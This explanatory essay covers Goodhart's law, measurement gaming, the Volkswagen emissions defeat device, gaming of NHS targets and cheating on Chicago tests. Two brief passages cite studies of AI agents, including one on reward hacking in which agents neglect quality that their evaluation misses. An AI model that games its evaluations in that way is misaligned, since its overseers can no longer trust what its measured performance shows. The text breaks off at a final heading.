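# Goodhart's law and the Volkswagen emissions scandal: how performance numbers are gamed and what they hide

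## What a measure, a target and Goodhart's law are

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point in 1975 about controlling the money supply. Writers now apply it to schools, hospitals, policing, scientific publishing and artificial intelligence. It is usually shortened to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", though Goodhart did not write that sentence. In the emissions scandal, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly only during tests. This looks like a textbook example of the law, but it could instead be simply a fraud, depending largely on what one takes the law to claim.

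### Measures, goals, targets and gaming

An example from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) can be used to explain most of the subject's terms. A teacher notices that students who ask questions in class learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks.

The teacher's goal is learning. A goal is what the people who use a measure want to know about or bring about. Learning is hard to see, so the teacher counts questions, which is easier. The count is a measure, a number that represents something harder to observe directly. Other writers call it a metric, an indicator or a proxy. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists some familiar examples: clicks for what readers like, pupils' test scores for how well a teacher teaches, and arrests for crime. Each measure is related to what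 it represents but is not the same thing.

Before the announcement, the count is only a measure, and perhaps a decent one. The announcement makes it a target, which is a measure tied to a reward, a penalty or a permission. Here the reward is a grade. In industry, a target is often tied to a permission, such as a licence to sell a product that has passed a test.

Some students will now read ahead and ask better questions, which is what the teacher hoped for. Others will ask what page the class is on, or ask things they already know. That is gaming: raising a measure by means that do not serve its goal, whether or not a rule forbids them. The student with the idle questions has broken no rule. A student who sneaks extra marks onto the tally sheet has certainly broken one, and is gaming too. The word carries no verdict on honesty, which is useful, because the verdict is often the thing in dispute.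 (Where a low number is the good one, as with exhaust gases, "raising" a measure means improving it.)

Gaming requires a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that serve the goal. Economists call this mismatch distortion. A teacher could reduce it by counting only the questions that helped the rest of the class, but would then have to judge every question. Manheim treats reducing the mismatch and stopping people from exploiting what remains of it as two separate jobs for anyone who designs a measure.

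### Goodhart on money

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to guide policy by the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, from cash alone to cash plus various kinds of bank deposit, and each total is called a monetary aggregate. In Goodhart's own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country naturally picked the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary policy in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

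By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock, a property boom and bust and a jump in inflation explained some of this, since they would have strained any relationship estimated in calmer years. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the central banks had chosen as targets. In a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists among those from its July 1975 conference in Sydney, he proposed the law that a statistical regularity which people have observed "will tend to collapse" once they put pressure on it in order to control something.

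Goodhart remembers his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it. Luck is another possible explanation for what he observed. If a central bank chooses the monetary aggregate with the best record from several, part of that record will be luck, which does not last. The chosen aggregate's performance would then decline the most even if nobody had reacted to the policy. Luck would not explain why a chosen aggregate ended up worse than the ones the bank had passed over, but Goodhart gives no figures in that account and does not say how often this happened.

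The original wording is about a regularity, a pattern in data that someone tries to use to control an outcome. It can apply even when nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to plan windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind there, and the previously accurate model will become inaccurate. In the classroom, asking questions may have gone together with learning because curious students did a lot of both. Once questions earn marks, incurious students ask them too, and the number of questions a student asks is no longer a good sign of curiosity.

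Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas. When a government changes its policy, people change their behaviour in response, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument but is somewhat more general, because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own conduct, or choose not to intervene when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the outcome.

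### Campbell on social indicators

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to tell whether public programmes work, seems to have described the problem before Goodhart. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, quote Campbell's 1969 prediction of "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once statistics came into public use as social indicators. He made the full statement in a 1970s paper, which a journal later reprinted as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt that indicator become, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

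Campbell counted two laws in that sentence. The first is that the number becomes less trustworthy, which is close to Goodhart's point. The second is that the activity being measured gets worse, which Goodhart's wording doesn't cover. In the classroom, the tally no longer identifies the good learners, though the teacher could go back to setting essays to find them. But the lesson has also filled up with pointless questions, so everyone may be learning less than before the teacher started counting.

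Campbell's police example shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. One easy response was to leave a complaint unrecorded until it had been solved, which made the statistic unreliable. Another response distorted sentencing as well. It used plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor and a defendant agree on a charge and a punishment to avoid a trial. Drawing on the work of the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reports that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

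The same paper describes the Texarkana experiment, in which private contractors gave extra teaching to disadvantaged children and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to items that were going to be on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal was better scores on that one test, and that they had achieved it. Most observers thought this scandalous. The defence works only if the measure and the goal are the same thing, and it is easier to make when the contract names only the measure. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but lost that value when the scores became the purpose of the teaching.

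Campbell called the evidence for his laws "predominantly anecdotal" and proposed that they held at least for the United States. His neatest example compares votes and census figures in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people distrusted the vote and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. One comparison from one city cannot establish a law, but it suggests that what depends on a number is a better guide to possible trouble than how well the number is guarded.

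### Strathern's sentence

The commonly quoted version comes from Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist. Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) was about the spread of audit through British universities, which faced growing national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. Strathern took the law from the scholar Keith Hoskin, who had already extended Goodhart's remark about money to every measure that becomes a target. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, connects the quoted sentence to examination performance. The example was the 2.1, or upper second-class degree, which distinguishes the people who have it less as more people expect to get one.

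Strathern's sentence covers any measure and any target, with no mention of statistics, control or corruption. It is this broad because it drops the qualifications in the earlier versions. Goodhart wrote that a regularity will *tend* to collapse, and in Campbell's version a little use brings a little pressure. In Strathern's, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Taken literally, this is false. A driving test is a target for everybody who takes it, and it still does a fair job of separating people who can drive from people who can't. Even the remark about the 2.1 describes a matter of degree. Thomas and Uminsky, who adopt Strathern's wording, are similarly inconsistent. They list as a principle that metrics "can, and will, be gamed", but a few pages later call gaming "almost inevitable".

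If every target ruined its measure, as the literal reading implies, there would also be no reason to ask which targets do, how badly, or whether the damage outweighs the extra effort they prompt. Those questions remain open because Goodhart wrote "tend".

### Error, bad measures and Goodhart's law

A number can be wrong for reasons unrelated to rewards. The teacher may lose count or credit a question to the wrong student. These ordinary measurement errors also happened before the announcement, and if they are random, they will mostly even out over a term.

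The distinction is less clear when someone selects on a noisy number, because the number can mislead even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height goes with skill, but the best few players among the very tallest people are unlikely to be the tallest few. Similarly, the student with the highest tally has probably had some luck in the counting and has learned a bit less than the tally suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as one of four kinds of Goodhart effect, and say it occurs with any inexact measure. It is a mild kind, since in their simple model high scorers are still better on average than the rest, though by less than their scores imply.

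A measure can also be bad from the start. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2017 study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined which entries in a patient's medical record best predict a future stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The data recorded a stroke only when someone had gone to a doctor, got the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely finding people who use a lot of health care. Neither gaming by patients nor rewards tied to the measure caused this flaw.

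One way to tell these faults apart is to imagine removing the reward. If the teacher stops giving marks for questions, students should stop asking idle ones, and the count may become informative again. The billing codes would still be just as poor a record of strokes. A single number can have both faults. An emissions test gentler than ordinary driving would understate every car's emissions, even if its maker had never tried to exploit the test. A car built to recognise the test adds a further error, which exists only because something depends on passing.

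### The Volkswagen case in outline

The Volkswagen scandal involved nitrogen oxides (NOx), harmful gases in diesel exhaust that the law limits. To check a car against the limit, a laboratory drives it on a dynamometer, a stand with rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a test cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that the authorities publish in advance, so that results from different cars are comparable. In simplified terms, a defeat device is a part or program that weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason.

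Volkswagen sold diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 in the United States with software that could recognise the official emissions test. During the test, the emission controls worked fully and the car met the NOx limit. In normal driving, the software weakened the controls and the car emitted far more NOx than the limit allowed. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the accusation public in September 2015, and criminal cases and large settlements followed. The goal was cleaner air, and the measure was the NOx that came out of the exhaust on the dynamometer. That measure became a target because the car had to meet the limit to be sold. The software was a form of gaming because it improved the test result without making the air outside the laboratory any cleaner.

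## When rewarding a number defeats its purpose

Economists have worked out in some detail when rewarding a number makes it a worse measure. But picking the highest scorers, as with the tall basketball players, is simpler than rewarding them, and it shows how much of Goodhart's law would still hold if nobody cheated.

### The four variants

The student whose top tally owed something to luck is an example of the regressional variant, one of four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. The size of the effect depends on how much of the measure is error. Suppose that pupils' learning follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that each pupil's score is their learning plus an independent error with the same distribution. If a pupil scores 3, learning and error each contributed half of that on average, because they are interchangeable. The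 pupil's expected learning is therefore 1.5.

Learning and error need not vary equally. If both are normal with an average of 0, the general rule, with variance meaning the square of the standard deviation, is:

- expected goal = score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the factor is 0.8, and a score of 3 implies expected learning of 2.4. Anyone who knows the variances can make this correction, and it doesn't change the ranking. In the original example, a pupil who scores 2 has an expected learning of 1, which is still less than the 1.5 expected for a pupil who scores 3.

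The extremal variant arises when selection reaches scores far outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Users may have simplified the relationship between the measure and the goal, for example by fitting a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so measured speed stops tracking damage in the strongest storms. Similarly, a pupil who asks four questions in a lesson may well be curious, but a pupil who asks forty would leave no time for teaching.

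In the causal variant, the user's intervention breaks the relationship, as when too many windmills change the wind that the planner's model predicted. In a school, pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some have better test technique. If a teacher trains everyone in technique, scores may rise on both tests, but the differences in technique shrink, so a pupil's score on one test predicts their score on the other less well. The teacher could also change the marks, which breaks the link between score and learning altogether.

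The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims, and it can occur even without a reward. Suppose an inspector accepts only batches that score well on a gauge, and the supplier knows which batches the gauge reads too high. The supplier can then submit the ones it most wants to get rid of from among those batches. The inspector still applies the rule correctly, but the supplier now uses it for its own ends. When the authority does offer a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill them. In such stories, the reward gives people a reason to look for ways to raise the count that the authority has overlooked.

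### Useless or harmful: the tail of the error

When errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that other kinds of error can make it useless or even harmful. They also treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and they study the candidates who remain as selection narrows to a smaller and smaller top fraction by the measure. They call the result the weak Goodhart's law when further selection does nothing for the goal, and the strong law when it makes the goal worse.

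The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. Errors that follow a power law have a heavy tail, and each doubling in size makes an error rarer by the same modest factor, about six in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples.

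Suppose that the goal has a ceiling, as with pupils who cannot learn more than the whole syllabus, and that the errors in their scores follow a power law. Raising the pass mark at first removes the weaker pupils, so the average knowledge of the rest goes up. But only pupils with an enormous error can reach a pass mark far above the ceiling. A pupil who knows everything needs almost as large an error as a pupil who knows nothing does, so knowledge hardly affects who passes. The average knowledge of those who pass falls back towards that of a randomly chosen group, which is an example of the strong law.

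An exponential distribution has a lighter tail than a power law and a heavier one than the normal. If the error follows this distribution, the average goal rises to a plateau, a result called the weak law, because each further rise in the bar removes strong and weak pupils in equal proportion. When goal and error are both normal, the average goal keeps rising, although the correlation between measure and goal among the pupils who pass slowly shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination benign. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, as when a few candidates are far better than the rest, the measure becomes more reliable at the top.

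Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with its goal. If everything is normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula allows selection down to about one candidate in fifty billion before the correlation among those selected fades. For heavier tails, they warn against keeping fewer than 14 per cent of candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit rises to 49 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rules of thumb, and they also vary with the goal. In an example where goal and error both followed power laws, the harm began only at around one candidate in four million.

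El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure estimated the user's satisfaction but underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which many people would accept. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score of any version was 56,539. They say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice. In practice, people who use a measure rarely see the goal directly, so they cannot observe the tail of the error either.

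In the example with a ceiling, selection ends up no worse than a random draw, even under the strong law. It can do worse only if large errors go together with low values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed such a case, in which the average value of the goal falls to its minimum as the bar rises. Gaming could easily produce this seemingly contrived case, because the people with most to gain from a false reading are often those whose true performance is worst.

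### Paying for part of a job

Economists analyse rewards in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it for pay. In the standard models, the agent had a single task, and incentives were weak because tying pay to results also ties it to luck, a risk most people dislike. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, thought this didn't explain why many contracts pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist and people respond strongly to incentive pay. Their explanation was that most jobs involve several tasks, so rewarding one affects how much attention the others get.

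One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that how burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on the total attention he gives it, not on how he divides that attention, and that people do a certain amount of work willingly. A contractor on a fixed fee will therefore do that amount and divide his attention as the owner asks.

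Now the owner adds a bonus for punctuality. However small the bonus, the contractor shifts all their attention from detail to punctuality, because an hour on either takes the same effort but only punctuality raises their pay. If a job done without attention to detail is worthless to the owner, the bonus destroys the whole value of the contract, so the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

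This result is extreme because the contractor can move an hour from one task to another without working any harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider less extreme cases, such as teachers whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills. The best bonus is smaller if teaching basic skills uses up energy that would have gone into teaching pupils to think, and larger if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other. An employer can therefore encourage an unmeasured task by lowering the reward for the tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction and rare in home remodelling. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality standards, so less of the job goes unmeasured.

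### Baker's model of distortion

The contractor merely neglects part of the job, whereas gaming takes effort of its own. The economist George Baker developed a model that covers both, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version of it. A worker chooses how much to do of two activities, a₁ and a₂. Leaving luck aside:

- value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂
- measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂
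- pay = salary + b × measure
- worker's cost = ½(a₁² + a₂²)

Each f is how much a unit of an activity adds to what the employer wants, each g is how much it adds to the number, and b is the bonus rate. Because effort rises with the square of the activity, each further unit is harder than the last. The worker does more of each activity until the bonus for another unit no longer outweighs the effort, which gives a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b. Neither formula contains an f, so what the employer wants affects what the worker does only to the extent that the number reflects it.

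Let a₁ be real effort and a₂ gaming. Each unit of real effort adds 1 to both value and the measure, while each unit of gaming adds 3 to the measure and nothing to value. At a bonus rate of 1, the worker chooses a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. The measure is then 1 + 9 = 10, but the value is 1. The worker's cost is ½(1² + 3²) = 5, so value minus cost is −4. The bonus is left out of this calculation because it only moves money from employer to worker. With no salary, the employer pays 10 for work worth 1 and loses 9, while the worker gains 5.

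When the rate is b, the measure is 10b, the value is b and the cost is 5b², so the net result is b − 5b².

| Bonus rate | Real effort | Gaming | Measure | Value | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

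The best bonus rate is 0.1, which yields a net result of 0.05. An employer who could pay for real effort directly would get 1 unit of it, for a net result of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A bonus based on this measure therefore yields at most a tenth of that, and a rate above 0.2 is worse than no bonus.

Gaming accounts for nine-tenths of the reading at every bonus rate in the table, including the best one. Lowering the bonus still helps, because value grows in proportion to the rate while cost grows with its square, so a small bonus produces some real effort at little cost. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a similar result for AI agents: limited optimisation of an imperfect measure can improve on the status quo even where unlimited optimisation ends in disaster.

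The general formula for the best rate is:

- best rate = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²)

Gibbons separates two influences on it, scale and alignment. Scale is harmless, because if a measure counted everything ten times over, the employer could divide the bonus rate by ten and lose nothing. Misalignment does reduce what the employer can achieve, and the loss depends on the angle between an arrow from the origin to (f₁, f₂) and another to (g₁, g₂). If the angle is small, the activities that raise the measure are largely the ones that raise value. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the achievable share of the best possible result is the square of the cosine of that angle. In the worked example, the angle is about 72 degrees and the squared cosine is 0.1, which matches the achievable 0.05 out of a possible 0.5.

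So far we have assumed that gaming adds no value but does no damage. Suppose instead that each unit of gaming reduces value by a third of a unit. The formula's numerator becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the best bonus is zero. If gaming does any more damage than that, even a tiny bonus leaves everyone, taken together, worse off.

Baker's model also shows that a strong past correlation with value doesn't make a number a good measure to reward. As Gibbons points out, the correlation can come from shared luck. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price both rise in a boom, yet a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect the long term. In the worked example, the worker makes neither kind of effort before the bonus exists, so any correlation between measure and value at that stage is luck and doesn't predict what the worker will do once the bonus arrives. The central banks that chose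 the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record were relying on this sort of evidence.

### Conditions that make a target dangerous

In Baker's model, a reward does more harm than good once the bonus rate exceeds twice the best rate. Five conditions make that likely, each by raising the actual rate or lowering the best one. Employers seem to be aware of at least some of these conditions. Van der Stede and Vargus (2007) found in *Performance Measure Properties* that car dealerships put most weight on measures that were less open to distortion and manipulation.

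1. The stakes are high. Besides increasing the waste, high stakes can make it worth paying the fixed costs of gaming. Suppose that the worker in the example must first spend 0.5 on equipment or expertise before any gaming is possible. Gaming brings the worker a gain of 4.5b², which exceeds 0.5 only when the bonus rate is above one third. Below that rate nobody games, the measure is accurate, and the net result reaches about 0.28. Just above it gaming arrives all at once, and the net result drops to about −0.72. A measure can therefore work well for years under modest rewards and fail suddenly when someone raises them.

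2. Important parts of the goal go unmeasured and compete with the measured parts for the same time. The competition matters. If two tasks are equally valuable and have separate costs, as in Baker's model, a reward for one of them leaves the other undone. But a worker who responds only to the bonus would not have done it anyway, so the reward still secures half of the attainable result. The house owner loses everything because the contractor takes attention away from work that would otherwise have got done. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the multitask model to AI agents, with a proof that they put too little effort into aspects of quality that their evaluation does not cover.

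3. Gaming is cheaper than improvement. If real effort and gaming draw on the same limited attention, the worker puts all of it into whichever raises the measure more per unit. At 3 against 1, that means nothing but gaming, and no bonus of any size produces value. At 0.9 against 1, the same worker would not game at all. A pass mark shows the effect on a whole market. Suppose that firms have the costs of the worked example and need a reading of 10 for permission to sell. The cheapest way to get there is 1 unit of real effort and 3 of gaming, at a cost of 5. Real effort alone would cost 50. If permission is worth 20 to each firm, the honest ones drop out and only those that game the test remain. None of them has any reason to go beyond 10.

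4. People can predict the test. Gaming usually prepares for one test in particular. Suppose that there are ten possible tests, all equally likely, and that each requires its own kind of gaming. A unit of any one kind then adds 3 to the measure one time in ten, or 0.3 on average. The achievable share of the best result rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, even though the worker still games a little for every test. The improvement disappears if the worker learns the choice beforehand, or can recognise the test while it is under way and behave differently for as long as it lasts.

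5. The people under judgement produce the reading themselves, or control how it comes about. Someone who fills in the form can change the number with very little effort. If a unit of gaming in the worked example added 10 to the measure instead of 3, the measure could deliver less than 1 per cent of the attainable result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed her pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

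### When the assumptions fail

The numbers in the worked example are invented, and much of the arithmetic depends on giving each activity its own separate cost. Budde examined what happens without that assumption, using an example in which only one of two activities is valuable but the measure counts both equally. Such a measure can deliver half of the attainable result if the costs are separate, and three quarters if doing one activity makes the other easier, because an ideal worker would then do some of both anyway. In the second case, the result depends on how closely the worker's actual efforts match the ideal ones, and the angle between the two original arrows no longer captures this.

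Gibbons's version also leaves out the worker's dislike of risk. When Budde puts it back, an employer may do better with a distorted measure than with a perfectly aligned one. In his example, this happens if the worker dislikes risk strongly enough. Effort responds much more to the distorted measure, so the employer can motivate the worker with a lower bonus rate, which makes the worker's pay depend less on luck.

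Another assumption is that the employer can reward only the number. In practice, a supervisor may notice that a reading of 10 came with very little value and withhold a discretionary bonus. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* analyses this combination of judgement and formula, which can reduce the distortion. But no court will enforce a promise to award the bonus fairly, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the firm values its reputation for keeping such promises. If the formula alone is nearly perfect, the firm can break its word and still manage well enough, so workers have no reason to believe the promise.

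The worker in Baker's model also cares only about pay and effort, whereas real people often care about the parts of a job that nobody measures. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, show that a firm can benefit from this by hiring managers who favour the poorly measured side of the work. Strong rewards for the well-measured side are then safer, because these managers won't neglect the rest. Hiring this way would not, however, stop a manager who was willing to falsify the well-measured number.

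Workers with careers ahead of them also want to impress future employers, and a good result this year may lead to a tougher target next year. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, found that once a model includes these pressures, more distortion can make a stronger bonus the better choice. So the rule that a more distorted measure deserves a weaker reward holds only when the bonus is people's main motivation.

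The assumption that the employer knows how gaming works is probably the one that fails most often. To calculate the best rate of 0.1, an employer has to know that a unit of gaming adds 3 to the measure. An employer who didn't know about the gaming would set the rate at 1 and expect a reading of 1. The actual reading would be 10, which should raise questions but would also look like the result of an outstanding year.

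## How employees manipulate the numbers they are judged by

Real employees can usually game a measure in several ways, whereas the worker in Baker's model had only one. The English health service of the early 2000s provides examples of most of these ways. In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing annual star ratings for its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. Each trust received a single score based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and collected evidence on how trusts responded.

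### Six kinds of gaming

Employees can shift effort from unmeasured work to measured work. A large English hospital met its target for new eye patients' appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients are known to have lost their sight as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

If the target is a fixed limit, people can do just enough to meet it. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and one study found a peak in waiting times at the four-hour mark. Some of that peak is an intended effect of the target, as staff hurry to see someone who has waited three and a half hours. But once a patient has waited more than four hours, seeing them sooner no longer improves the score, so staff have less reason to hurry.

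Employees who have some control over which cases are counted can choose the easy ones. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) cites several studies in which American schools placed more pupils in special education once test scores had consequences. In Chicago, the official results left out many of these pupils. Surgeons are also said to avoid high-risk patients when hospitals publish death rates. The motive is plausible, because only about 2 per cent of patients die, so one extra death makes a big difference to a surgeon's yearly figure. But Bevan and Hood describe the evidence as anecdotal.

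Employees can also shift results from one period to another. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the weeks when the government measured emergency waiting times. Managers also hold output back if they expect a good result to bring a tougher target next year. Bevan and Hood quote a 1958 study of Soviet industry, according to which a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan "but never 125 per cent".

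Employees can often change a count by stretching the definitions it depends on. When a target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival.

Finally, people can record numbers they know to be false. Leaders at the US Veterans Health Administration faced a demanding waiting-list target and created a fake waiting list that met it, which became a scandal in 2014 (*Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?*, W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016).

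Falsification is the only one of the six methods that always involves a lie, and it isn't necessarily the most harmful. The hospital that cancelled the eye appointments could have reported every waiting time accurately.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

English ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 the target became a key part of their star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

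Around the eight-minute limit, the number of ambulance responses should decline fairly smoothly as times get longer. The Commission for Health Improvement, a health service inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some times to under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified responses of between eight and nine minutes. Crews could produce a smaller bump honestly, by rushing to meet the limit when they are seven minutes into a journey.

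Trusts could also improve their figures without altering the recorded times. They decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. They had some freedom over when to start the clock. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would raise the overall percentage but make people in rural areas wait longer.

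Bevan and Hood do not know how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody checked the figures systematically. A rough comparison is possible for emergency departments, where inspectors also surveyed patients. Officially, the share of patients who spent four hours or less there rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to about 95 per cent in the spring of 2004. In the surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05. Patients may misremember, but the surveys suggest a real improvement, though a much smaller one than the official figures showed.

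Gaming was common but far from universal. Studies found it in between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who share the government's goals and don't manipulate their figures, from "reactive gamers", who share the goals but game when they have a reason and an opportunity. They worry that honest triers will see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and become gamers too. Central government had little incentive to stop the gaming, because the reported improvements also counted as its own success.

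### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In Chicago, school staff were supposed to erase stray marks and darken faint answers on pupils' answer sheets before the school district scored them. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' answers to every question on the city's standard multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000 to look for classrooms in which a teacher or administrator had tampered with the sheets.

Cheating should leave a trace in the scores, which jump in one year and fall back in the next because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain against all the others, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

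- fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A classroom that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher produced the same first-year gain and the pupils then made ordinary progress, ranking 0.50, the score would be only 1.15.

Cheating should also leave a trace in the answers. The quickest method is to change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, which creates a block of identical answers. Pupils in such a class may also get hard questions right while missing easy ones.

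Suspicious answ的 patterns and large score fluctuations can each have innocent causes, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. In most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, large fluctuations were far more common than that weak relationship would predict. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms each year, depending on the cutoffs.

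The true figure was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered some answer sheets themselves, correcting six answers for half of a class, their method caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4 per cent. They also left out a widespread practice that a teacher could defend as good test technique, in which somebody had filled in the blanks at the end of the test with the same letter for nearly every pupil. The method wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated good teachers.

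In spring 2002 the school district allowed supervised retests of more than 100 classrooms, a few weeks after the original test. The table gives average gains since the previous year, in the test's standard points.

| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
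| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

Randomly chosen classrooms lost only about 2 points on the retest, so the drops in the first two rows are too large to be ordinary variation. The second row is especially worrying because those classes had made about half of a normal year's progress, but their original scores looked normal.

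Cheating increased in low-scoring classrooms when the district attached penalties to low scores. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon also began to hold back pupils with low scores. In a classroom one standard deviation below average, these policies raised the probability of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Cheating did not change significantly in above-average classrooms. The district could close a school on probation and reassign its staff, but it did not do this to any elementary school in the period.

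Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, which needed two sets of correct answers. Teachers most often cheated for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the norm that decided whether a school went on probation.

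### Goals in the laboratory

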